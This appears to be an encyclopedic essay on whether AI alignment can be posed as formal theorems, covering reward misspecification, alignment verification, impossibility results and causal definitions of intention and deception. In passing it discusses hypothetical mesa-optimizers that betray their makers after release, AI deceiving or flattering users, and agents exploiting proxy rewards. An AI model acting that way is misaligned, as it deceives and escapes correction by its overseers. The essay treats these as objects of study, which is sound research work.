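# Whether AI alignment problems can be posed as well-defined theorems

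## What it takes to state an alignment problem as a theorem

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in 1960, before the field existed, when he warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Most work on the problem today is experimental. Developers train a model on human judgements of its answers, look for misbehaviour, and train again. A smaller group of researchers formalizes the problem by replacing words such as "intend" and "value" with mathematical definitions, then proves things about them. Researchers dispute whether alignment can be formalized. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment is not well defined, because human intentions and values do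 not amount to one stable target. A month earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) had published a definition of misalignment with accompanying theorems in *Alignment via Generalization*.

A theorem needs defined objects, a property that those objects have or lack, assumptions, and a quantifier ("for every" or "there exists") that fixes how much the theorem covers. Euclid's theorem on primes has all four. It states that for every finite list of prime numbers, there exists a prime missing from the list. The word "finite" is an assumption, and without it the claim is false, since a list of all the primes is missing none. The claim "advanced AI will deceive its makers" leaves unspecified which systems count as advanced, how their makers trained them, what counts as deceiving, and whether the claim covers every such system or only some. The quantifier matters because one deceptive system would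 prove that some deceive, while a proof that all of them do would have to cover systems that nobody has built.

### A world with three states

Alignment theorists take most of their mathematical objects from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. An agent is whatever chooses the actions. Its world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The agent is trained, or assumed, to maximize the sum of its rewards or their average per step.

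*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a process small enough to work out by hand. Its three states, here called Waiting, Effort and Payoff, have rewards of 0, −1 and, say, 20. The agent can move or stay. A move from Waiting reaches Effort one time in a hundred. A move from Effort always leads to Payoff, and after Payoff the agent always returns to Waiting. An agent that always moves takes 102 steps on average for the round trip and earns 19, about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. An agent that reaches Effort and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

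Now suppose the designer, to encourage the agent, sets the reward for Effort to +1 instead of −1. Under this altered reward, the round trip earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in Effort earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the altered reward therefore stays in Effort forever, and the person it works for gets the worst possible outcome. But if a move out of Waiting succeeds one time in ten, the trip takes 12 steps and earns 1.75 per step, so the same mistake does no harm. The mistake is harmful only when the probability of success is below 1/19. So the claim that rewarding an intermediate step leads the agent astray is true only under an assumption about how hard the goal is to reach. Marklund and colleagues prove a broader version for this one process, covering a whole class of such mistakes, and leave richer environments to future work.

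### From a wish to a statement

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the basic idea that an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. One version is that the AI does what its user wants. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) provide most of what is needed to state this version exactly. They wanted a test, like a driving test, that a person could give to any robot.

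The formal statement represents the AI as a policy, which specifies only what the system does in each listed state of the world. Two models that make the same choices in all those states count as the same policy, even if one behaves well only because it expects an inspection. The policy also leaves out what the system would do in situations not on the list.

The formal statement treats "its user" as one person. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the standard description of alignment leaves open whose values count, and distinguishes those on whose behalf a system acts (users, designers, companies) from those it affects. The word "user" picks one member of the first group. If the assistant harms a neighbour on the user's behalf, that harm counts in the statement only as much as the user minds it.

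Turning "wants" into a reward function R loses the most. Großmann repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what a want might be: an instruction, an intention, a preference, an interest or a value. R can stand for any of these, so someone has to choose one before there is a right R. R also never changes, which leaves out people who change their minds and people whose minds the AI changes. Brown and colleagues relax the assumption that the person can write R down. The person may only be able to answer questions that reveal it.

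That leaves "does". Write V(π, s) for the total reward that a policy π can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and V(best, s) for the most that any policy can expect from there. Brown and colleagues call π ε-value aligned when

V(best, s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε for every state s.

With ε = 0 the alignment is exact. In the three-state world, if each step's reward counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, the best policy is worth about 37 from Effort and sitting there is worth −100, so the sitting policy meets the definition only if ε is about 137 or more. Because the definition must hold in every state, a policy that is ruinous in one rare state fails even if its average over all the states is excellent. The definition leaves out how a policy gets its reward, so a policy that uses a method the user would hate still passes unless R already penalizes that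 method.

The statement "Policy π is ε-value aligned in this environment with a person whose reward function is R" is now true or false, but it only applies a definition. To get a theorem, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always picks an action that is best by some reward function of its own, R′, and that both R and R′ are weighted sums of the same known features of a state. Under these assumptions, a person can verify exact alignment with a short test if the robot answers questions about its weights, rewards, values or preferences between courses of action. If the person can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible in general.

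The test checks that every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. It does not require equal rewards, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The reverse condition, that every policy optimal under R is also optimal under R′, would be too weak. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere would satisfy it, because every policy is optimal under that reward, including the user's favourite.

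### Exact and beside the point

Suppose a researcher states the alignment problem as building a machine that is smarter than a given person and has that person's preferences, and suppose "preferences" and "smarter" already have agreed definitions. One solution is to scan the person's brain, run the scan as a simulation, and let the simulated person pause the outside world whenever she likes, to think for as long as she needs. The machine has her preferences because it is a copy of her, and it outthinks her because it has more time. This meets every condition, except that if she wants to win an election herself, the copy may want the copy to win it.

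This statement doesn't capture what people worry about in alignment, because nobody can scan a brain that well and AI companies make their systems by training them. One could repair it by requiring a machine that learns the person's preferences quickly and without damaging them. That version is closer to the worry but less exact, because "quickly" and "damaging" need definitions.

A statement is well defined when each of its terms has a fixed meaning, so that it is true or false whether or not anyone can find out which. It is adequate when its terms agree with the informal ideas they stand for on the cases that matter. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and exactness was only one of his tests for a good explication. The brain-scan problem shows that a statement can be well defined without being adequate.

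Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua separate the formal problem from the question of whether it captures what people want. Nobody can write "drive safely and comfortably" as one formula, so they replace it with a large population of narrower requirements, such as avoiding collisions in hazardous situations. Each requirement has its own measure of loss, range of situations and limit on acceptable loss, and the system trains on a sample of them. They define the "mis-alignment gap" by squaring the amount by which the system exceeds each limit, averaging this over the whole population, and subtracting the same average over the training sample. Their first theorem gives the amount of data needed to estimate that gap. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, it takes 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples to come within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. This result is precise, but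 they list as an open question whether the requirements capture what people mean by safe and comfortable driving. They name mathematics as an exception, because when the task is to prove a given theorem and a sound proof checker marks the attempt, the criterion and the goal coincide.

Much of Großmann's argument under the heading that alignment is "not well-defined" is about adequacy. People disagree about values, values drift, and AI systems may contribute to the drift. This makes it hard to choose R, but the inequality above still holds or fails for any R that someone does choose. One of Großmann's points does concern whether the problem is well-defined. If nobody fixes the relevant intention in advance, almost any harm can count afterwards as "unintended", and a theorem would have no settled fact to describe. Großmann proposes fixing the target beforehand.

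In other cases the worry is clear but nobody has stated it precisely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, by first working out why its answers are normally good. One of its researchers writes that this hope sounds sensible in English but that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture.

### Four kinds of result

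Impossibility theorems, which prove that no method meets a stated list of conditions, get the most attention. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a typical one, which states that no procedure for verifying alignment can be at once sound (it passes only aligned systems), complete (it passes all of them) and tractable (its running time stays manageable as systems grow). A designer can still give up one condition, for instance by accepting a fast checker that rejects some aligned systems. The order of the quantifiers matters too. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity, but for any particular case, some other verifier may be able to certify it.

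Complexity bounds describe how much computing time, data or questioning a task requires. The bound of 3,506 requirements above is encouraging, but Großmann collects discouraging ones. Agarwal (2026) showed that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method avoids an explosion of computing time on the hardest cases. For architectures that can run any program, the same question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always answers it correctly. These bounds concern the worst case, as Großmann grants, and a restricted system or a narrow property may be easy to check.

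A worst-case guarantee is the positive counterpart, and it holds in every case that the assumptions allow. The driving-test theorem is one, since it covers every robot that is rational in the required sense, though real robots may not be. Some guarantees are also asymptotic. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026, describes these as guarantees that a training method's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks.

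Finally, some guarantees hold only relative to a human judge. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) introduces an "alignment verifier", a function that takes any sequence of events and returns 1 if it accords with human interests and 0 if it does not. A reward function then counts as aligned if every policy that comes close to maximizing it produces, with high probability, sequences marked 1. The definition is complete, but it leaves the verifier unspecified, along with all the difficult questions about human interests. The verifier is a black-box judge, meaning that a theorem relies on its verdicts without defining them. Black-box judges let theorists prove results about human approval without a theory of it, but those results are only as reliable as the judge's verdicts.

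### Who works on this in 2026

Courses now cover the subject. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is teaching "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment" this autumn, and the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, devotes a week to safety guarantees. Roth is also a research scientist at Resolution, the best funded of the groups discussed here. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

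ARC has the narrower aim of estimating how often a network would do something catastrophic by analysing its internal computation, without waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in tests. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director estimates about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The plan also needs what the ARC researcher calls "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs for goodness. ARC has spent very little time on that recently, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

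## The objection that alignment concepts are too vague

The ARC researcher who wants "something to align to" expects that somebody could eventually write it down. Many people who know the field doubt this, and their doubt rests on four premises:

1. A theorem can only be about terms that have exact definitions.
2. The terms in which people state the alignment problem ("intend", "want", "deceive", "value", "safe") have no exact definitions.
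3. Nobody can at present replace these terms with exact definitions that agree with them on the cases that matter.
4. A theorem whose definitions disagree with the ordinary terms on those cases is not about alignment.

If all four are true, alignment has no theorems today, even if some papers' titles suggest otherwise. The first premise has an exception, because a theorem can use a black-box judge without defining it. Few people dispute the second. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He called the definition very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear how to define what the person wants.

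The dispute is about the third premise, and people reach it by different routes:

- (a) The words never had exact meanings, so a definition has nothing to match. Großmann holds this about human values and intentions. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a growing consensus that technical attempts to formalize safety or fairness have basic limits, partly because designers cannot be sure where their systems will end up in use.
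- (b) Any definition of "safe" has to mention what people value, so it only "passes the buck". The phrase comes from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah.
- (c) The field has no agreed basic theory, so formal work is premature. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this case in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*
- (d) Nothing exists to check a definition against. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, gave this in 2022 as his reason for having kept away from the field for years.

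A person can hold one of these views without the others. Shah is content to work with concepts he cannot define, while Aaronson wants theorems and complains that he has too few.

### Replacing a word with a definition

Carnap would have agreed that "deceive" has no exact meaning, but he would not have seen that as an obstacle. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set four requirements for an explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, exact, fruitful (meaning that it appears in many general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three requirements allow. One of his examples was "fish", which once included whales because it covered more or less anything that lived in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that fits the old usage less well but supports many more general statements. Carnap concluded that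 it makes little sense to ask whether an explication is correct, because the old word is too inexact for the question to have a definite answer. We can only ask how satisfactory the explication is compared with its rivals.

Großmann describes a case where the choice is harder. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from the numerical representations that software uses for words. They wanted to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". An exact definition of "biased link" formalizes someone's prior judgement that the first link is a stereotype and the second is part of the word's meaning. Carnap would call this ordinary explication. Großmann takes it to show that the target is contested, since verdicts about bias change with the choice of words, attributes and metrics.

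The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that explication changes the subject. In a 1963 essay, he imagined a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart and is given a physiology textbook. The book may be accurate, but it answers a different question. Carnap replied in the same volume that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, while a formal concept is like a microtome, an instrument that slices tissue for a microscope, which does one job far better.

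Which side is right depends on the question. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot that flatters its users is deceiving them is asking about the ordinary concept of deception, the kind of question Strawson had in mind. A theorem about a variable labelled "deception" does not help them without an argument connecting the variable to that concept. An engineer who has to rule out one kind of failure in a system that runs a power grid needs a precise technical definition of that failure. Problems arise when the engineer's theorem is presented to the public as a result about "deception", because people may take the word in its ordinary sense.

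Strawson's complaint leaves open how much a given mismatch matters. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests judging this by looking for a concept's "true name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working when something optimizes hard against it. His example is mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a designer wants to stop a program from leaking a secret number X through a signal Y, and tests for leaks by checking that X and Y are uncorrelated. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances and the program sends Y = X², the correlation is zero. Yet anyone who sees Y = 0 knows the secret, and anyone who sees Y = 1 has narrowed it to two values. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the secret's 1.58 bits. A program with an incentive to leak would find signals like this one. If the mutual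 information is zero, X and Y are independent, so no method can recover anything about X from Y.

By this test, a definition of deception fails if a trained system could count as non-deceptive under it and still mislead people, even if the definition fits everyday examples well. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* thought one success was weak evidence and suggested looking for a range of cases in which people have found effectively perfect stand-ins.

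*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* proposes a way to prove results about mesa-optimizers without defining them exactly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that runs a search of its own, possibly for a goal that its training never aimed at. An earlier paper defined mesa-optimizers by their "internal search", which is too vague for a proof because nobody has defined internal search. The prospectus instead suggests "tight" definitions, which deliberately cover too much. If a researcher proves that a system never does anything in the wide category, it also never does the dangerous thing inside that category, and nobody has to define the dangerous thing exactly. One candidate for the wide category is any error on inputs outside the training data. A model that waits until its release to betray its makers commits such an error, so a guarantee of no errors would rule out the betrayal.

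This makes premise 4 too strong. A definition can disagree with the ordinary word and still yield a theorem about alignment, provided that it errs only by counting aligned behavior as misaligned. But such definitions are hard to satisfy. Nobody can guarantee that a large network will make no errors, and a guarantee of few errors is much weaker. A system that errs once in a million decisions will err ten times in ten million, and all ten errors may occur where they do the most damage.

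### Passing the buck

In the comments on Christiano's definition, Shah argued at length about formal safety with Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on a theory of learning agents. Kosoy planned to state a protocol by which an AI learns from its user, state assumptions about the world, and then prove a bound on average regret over a stated set of prior beliefs. Regret is the value an agent loses by not knowing from the start what kind of world it is in. An AI with a low bound would do nearly as well by the user as an AI that knew everything relevant.

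Shah named two things that would change his mind about such work. One was a mathematical definition that captured safety without shifting the hard part elsewhere. The other was a program that, given unlimited computing time, took in an AI system and returned "safe" or "unsafe" in a way he would trust. He thought the existing definitions only shifted the hard part. A regret bound shifts it to the prior beliefs, which have to include the truth about what the user wants. He applied the same standard to the approach he favoured, saying that Christiano's definition shifts the hard part to the word "trying".

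Shah's pessimism was mostly about assumptions. In his example, a bridge designer assumes that no force above some value K will act on the bridge, proves that it will stand, and then sees it collapse from resonance. Kosoy replied that a proof covering every force below K already covers resonance, which follows from the equations of a simple oscillator whether or not the designer has thought of it. Both could be right. If a structure has one percent of the damping that would stop it from swinging at all, a push timed to its natural rhythm moves it 50 times as far as the same push held steady. A theorem about steady forces up to K doesn't cover this, but a theorem about all forces up to K, however timed, does. To prove the second theorem, the designer would have had to build something much stronger, or else give up the proof. Kosoy had the second theorem in mind, while Shah feared that designers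 would prove the first without noticing. With anything as complicated as the real world, Shah expected researchers either to prove nothing or to prove things from assumptions that do not hold.

Shah also thought that informal research could use loose assumptions that mathematics cannot express, such as "a person thinking for a day is safe". Kosoy answered by formalizing this example, treating the person's day of thought as a function from questions to answers. If this function belongs to a class that a given neural network can learn accurately, and if it is safe in some formal sense, for instance that its answers never lead to large losses in the long run, then Kosoy argued that a network that imitates the person is safe too. Shah expected to find at least one of the assumptions in this argument implausible.

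Kosoy's small theorem relies on an assumption it doesn't prove, but so does every theorem in engineering. A proof that a bridge will stand assumes a value for the strength of steel. That is acceptable because a laboratory can measure the strength by pulling a steel bar apart, but nobody has a comparable test for a person's day of thought.

Kosoy also charged the informal side with vagueness. If an AI infers a person's goals from behaviour and gets them badly wrong, it could be described as trying to do what the person wants and failing, or as pursuing something else. She argued that the right description depends on how an observer interprets the algorithm, whereas actual safety does not. Shah agreed that the distinction is fuzzy but said that most real cases would be clear enough to anyone with all the facts.

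Aaronson met the same obstacle in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Theorems from around 1990 show how a weak but honest checker can force a powerful, untrustworthy prover to tell the truth, and in 2022 OpenAI's alignment team hoped they would help people supervise an AI smarter than themselves. But each of these theorems starts from a statement already in mathematical form. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson asked how anyone would put "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into that form, and suggested that doing so is about 90 percent of the problem.

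In 2025, Gabriel and Keeling proposed a political version of this move, in which AI is aligned with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to decide which values are correct. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one right value system, but points out that someone still has to define a fair process.

The research group Orthogonal, founded by Tamsin Leake, argued in 2023 that because human concepts are vague, an AI's goal should consist entirely of formal mathematics. An AI that has to interpret a human concept will do so through its own picture of the world, which it rebuilds as it learns, so "make people happy" may come to mean something else once the AI has a new idea of what a person is, whereas a formula keeps its meaning. Critics answered that no equation tells a robot how to get someone out of a burning house, and that people who cannot reduce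 their own morality to a formula have no reason to trust one in a machine. Orthogonal's candidate formula is written in exact symbols but takes its values from a real person. It picks out, inside a mathematical model of the world, an occasion on which that person read a question and wrote an answer, and then refers to what they would have written had the question been different.

### Waiting for a theory of intelligence

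Mitchell's 2022 article starts with DWIM ("do what I mean"), a command on an old computer that guessed what the user had intended to type and was often right. She sees alignment as the same task on a much larger scale, and she doubts that current methods accomplish it. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which looked better, and some hoped to teach kindness the same way. Mitchell thinks this underestimates how much ethical ideas depend on context. People want an assistant to be truthful but also to withhold a truth that would betray a confidence or endanger someone, and nobody can list all the exceptions.

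Mitchell's main objection is to the view of intelligence behind the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so designers must choose which goal to insert. Mitchell finds no support for this in psychology or neuroscience. Human intelligence develops together with goals, values, a sense of self and a culture, and she expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. If its goals grow out of its upbringing, an engineer could not insert the right one. She concludes that without a science of intelligence, "we cannot even define the problem".

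Part of the article is now dated. Mitchell called the grasp of humanlike concepts AI's most important open problem, but today's models can discuss the exceptions to truthfulness at length. In August 2026, on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why*, she described the difficulty as one of measurement, arguing that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt those that psychologists use on babies and animals. A cautionary example from animal research is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.

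Brown and colleagues define an aligned policy without mentioning intelligence, and their definition would apply even to a thermostat, so Mitchell's objection doesn't affect it. But their theorem about short tests assumes a robot with its own reward function, which is close to the picture Mitchell rejects. Her objection therefore bears on whether real machines meet the theorem's assumptions.

Kosoy agrees with Mitchell that alignment needs a theory of agents, and she is trying to build a mathematical one. In an interview with Petillo for a series on AI safety, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it belongs to, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this into an exact definition that covers machines, humans and any aliens. It has to cover humans because a theory of how an AI learns a person's values must formally define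 what it means for a person to have values. She found the orthogonality thesis convincing once she saw that a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) could represent values and that an optimal policy for that function could represent the agent, because nothing in the mathematics then ties competence to any particular values. This argument holds for idealized agents, but whether trained networks resemble them is an open question, and Kosoy says that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning works.

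The best-known defence of starting before such a theory exists is Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). In its fictional world, people build rockets and want to reach the Moon but have no Newtonian mechanics. A mathematician is working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her visitor objects that no cannon is that powerful and that nobody wants to send a cannonball round the Earth. She replies that she is studying the cannonball to understand the problem, not as a way to reach the Moon. Nobody in her world could describe a path to the Moon even in principle, and more powerful engines would not fix that.

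The parable persuades because readers know that orbits have an exact theory. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked in 2018 whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physics defines exactly, or more like evolutionary fitness, which is indispensable but which nobody can write as an equation for an actual animal. If it is like fitness, the cannonball stage may never lead to an orbit. Kosoy later discussed the dispute in a review of her essay *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, placing Ngo on one side and Yudkowsky and herself on the other. She judged that none of the main participants had changed their views much.

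### Something that can show you are wrong

Aaronson had followed the worries about superintelligent AI since about 2006 without joining in. In a 2022 talk, he said that in his experience, progress in any science needs either experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory. Quantum computing relied on theory for decades, because people could prove theorems about machines that nobody could yet build at scale. Alignment, however, "seemed to have neither". Aaronson worried that researchers would therefore have no way to notice when they took a wrong path, and would end up working on whatever their leaders thought important. In his May 2023 slides, *Reform AI Alignment*, he reduced the requirement to something outside yourself that "can tell you when you're wrong".

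By Aaronson's account, more experiments had become possible by 2022 because researchers could try safety measures on GPT-3 and similar systems, which were no danger to the world, and see what happened. By October 2025 he was describing progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical", and he feared that ideas which only work empirically would stop working against a superintelligence.

This answers only part of the objection. Researchers can now test a definition of deception by training a model to mislead people and checking whether the definition classifies the model as deceptive. But this tests the definition only against deceptions that people have thought of, not those that a system much cleverer than its examiners might use.

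In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi started from the lack of experiments and looked to theoretical computer science, where researchers often reason about algorithms nobody has written. One of their tools is reduction, which shows that a problem is hard by showing that an easier one is already hard, just as a person who cannot run five kilometres cannot run a marathon. Shimi applied this to the objection that human values keep changing. Arguments that optimizing a proxy goes wrong usually assume a fixed true objective, which critics say people don't have. But if designers cannot hit a fixed target, they presumably cannot hit a moving one, so the discouraging results still apply.

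Shimi left open whether aligning AI with changing values is harder than aligning it with fixed ones, and it may not be. If AI systems help to change people's values, as Großmann warns, those values may move closer to what the systems already do. The systems would then match people's values more easily, though nobody would call the result alignment. An impossibility proof for fixed values may extend to changing ones, but a safety guarantee for fixed values does not.

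Mathematics can sometimes provide the outside check by itself, showing that a question is badly posed without any appeal to intuition. Christiano conjectured that when a neural network has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random network, some short argument explains why. The conjecture needs a clear definition of a random network. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar studied networks with random weights that are exponentially wider than they are deep. They found that in many of them the output hardly depends on the input, so the conjecture isn't meaningful for those networks. For different inputs to give unrelated outputs, the function that each artificial neuron applies must average zero over normally distributed inputs. The most common choice, the ReLU, fails this condition, but a ReLU shifted down by a suitable constant meets it.

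A proof of this kind can expose an empty or inconsistent definition, but it cannot show that a consistent definition of "deception" matches what people mean by the word. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that success at alignment may require a lot of conceptual research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. Choosing definitions is an example of such research.

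### How "computable" became exact

Mathematicians have made a vague concept exact before. In the early 1930s, they called a function "effectively calculable" if a person could work out its values by following fixed rules. They agreed on examples, such as adding two numbers or testing whether a number is prime, and for most purposes they needed no definition, since they could show that a function was calculable by giving the rules. Logicians needed a definition once they suspected that some problems could not be solved by any method, because proving this means ruling out every possible method. Similarly, in alignment, one example is enough to show that a system deceives, but proving that it never will requires a definition that covers every way of deceiving.

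Alonzo Church proposed in 1934 that the calculable functions are those definable in the lambda calculus, a notation he had invented. Kurt Gödel found the proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory. Church's student Stephen Kleene tried to refute the proposal by constructing a calculable function that the notation could not define, saw why the attempt had to fail, and became a supporter overnight. Church and Kleene then proved that the lambda calculus defines the same functions as a quite different definition that Gödel had proposed.

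In 1936 Alan Turing analyzed what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, because symbols that differ too little look alike. The clerk also takes in a limited stretch of paper at a glance, has finitely many relevant states of mind, and makes one small change at a time. A simple machine can imitate each of these steps, so it can calculate whatever the clerk can. Turing also showed that his machines compute the same functions that can be defined in Church's notation, but his analysis of the clerk convinced Gödel. Emil Post, who had independently arrived at a similar model, still objected to the word "definition" because he thought it disguised a discovery about the limits of human beings, one that needed continual verification.

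The result does well on Carnap's requirements. It is exact and simple, fits the agreed examples, and has been very fruitful, beginning with Turing's proof that no method settles every question of first-order logic. Its similarity to the informal concept is imperfect, since it counts some functions as computable even though their values would take longer than the age of the universe to work out. This does not matter for a proof that no method exists, because the definition is too broad, like the "tight" definitions above.

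The logician Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that an intuitive concept can sometimes support more precise conclusions than Carnap allowed. By "informal rigour" he meant drawing such conclusions by reflecting on a concept before anyone has defined it. His example was logical validity, the idea that a statement is true whatever its terms refer to. Any statement derivable by the rules of first-order logic is valid, because the rules plainly preserve validity. Any valid statement is true in every structure that set theory can describe, because each structure is one way for the terms to refer. Gödel had proved that any first-order statement true in every such structure is derivable by the rules. The intuitive concept of validity therefore applies to exactly the same first-order statements as the two formal concepts, derivability and truth in every structure.

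The same approach does not work for deception. The inner condition is that a system asserts something it represents as false because it gains from the listener believing it. Nearly everyone would call that deception, although "represents" and "because" need definitions of their own. The outer condition, which every deception meets, is that the listener ends up with a false belief that the system could have prevented. Misleading truths, convenient silences, bluffs at poker and a weather forecaster's honest mistake can all meet the outer condition without meeting the inner one, so no theorem can show that the two are equivalent. The formal definitions of deception that researchers have proposed each draw the line somewhere between these conditions.

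"Computable" was also easier to define for other reasons. Its rival definitions turned out to be equivalent, whereas the candidate definitions of what a person wants conflict in ordinary cases, as when someone who has asked for help to stop smoking asks for a cigarette. Turing could describe the clerk's work by its observable steps, while deception depends on what the deceiver believes and wants. A function also stays the same however people define "computable", but a system trained against a definition of deception learns whatever behaviour the definition permits, including any kind of deception it leaves out. Cryptographers, who later gave "secure" an exact meaning, had to account from the start for adversaries that exploit such gaps.

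## Formal definitions of intention, deception and goals

Researchers have now defined "intend", "deceive" and "goal", three words that people often cite when they argue that alignment is too vague for theorems. Most of the definitions use causal models, which describe what would happen if someone changed one part of a system and left the rest alone.

### Causal models and causal games

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation determines one variable from its causes. In a model of a bombing raid, let A be 1 if the pilot drops his bombs and 0 if he stays at home, let F be 1 if a munitions factory burns down, and let C be 1 if the civilians who live beside it die. The equations are F = A and C = A. To model evacuating the civilians, we replace the equation for C with C = 0, which causal modellers call an intervention. F still equals A, so the factory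 still burns if the pilot drops his bombs. Ordinary algebra would give the wrong answer, because F = A and C = A imply F = C, so setting C = 0 would mean the factory survives.

Most models also include background variables, such as the weather, whose values are random. A complete list of those values is called a setting. The setting and the pilot's choice together determine every other variable.

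A structural causal influence model marks some variables as decisions and some as utilities. A decision has no equation, because the agent chooses its value by following a policy. Utilities are numbers, and the agent aims to maximize their expected total. If several agents have their own decisions and utilities, the model is a causal game. Theorists usually assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

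### Two bombers

Philosophers have long compared two pilots who fly the same raid. The strategic bomber wants to destroy a factory and knows that civilians will die. The terror bomber wants the civilians to die. Their actions and the results are identical, so an adequate definition of intention has to distinguish the pilots by something else.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose a strategic bomber can fly a raid that would burn a factory and kill civilians. He gains 100 units of utility if the factory burns, loses 20 if civilians die, and loses 10 for the danger of the flight, so the raid is worth 70 to him and staying at home is worth 0. If the factory were certain to burn anyway, staying at home would be worth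 100, so he would not fly. If the civilians were certain to die anyway, staying at home would be worth −20, so he would still fly. He therefore intends to destroy the factory but does not intend to kill the civilians.

The terror bomber gets 100 if civilians die, nothing for destroying the factory, and the same −10 for the flight, so the raid is worth 90 to him. He intends the deaths, because if they were certain anyway, he would stay at home and get 100. If only the factory's destruction were certain, he would still fly.

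In general, an agent who does a intends to affect a group of variables O if O is part of some group O′ for which

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O′ held at the values that a would give it)

for some alternative act a′, and no smaller group inside O′ meets the same condition. U is the agent's expected utility. The definition uses groups because of people like Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people and gets 50 units for each death. If either death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to bring about the other. A test that took one death at a time would find that he intended neither. The condition about smaller groups keeps out by-products, such as the civilians in the strategic bomber's raid.

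The alternative a′ comes from a "reference set", which the modeller picks. For example, if a man takes a job that both pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, he counts as intending to earn the money when the alternative is unemployment, but not when it is another job with the same pay.

The definition so far identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values of them it intends. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that the agent intends the best value it considers possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agent may have no control over whether the best value occurs. Suppose that on one night in ten an earthquake kills far more people in the city than a raid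 would, and that the terror bomber, who has to decide before he knows whether there will be an earthquake, values those deaths at 200. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, he intends to bring about the earthquake's deaths but not the deaths from his own bombs.

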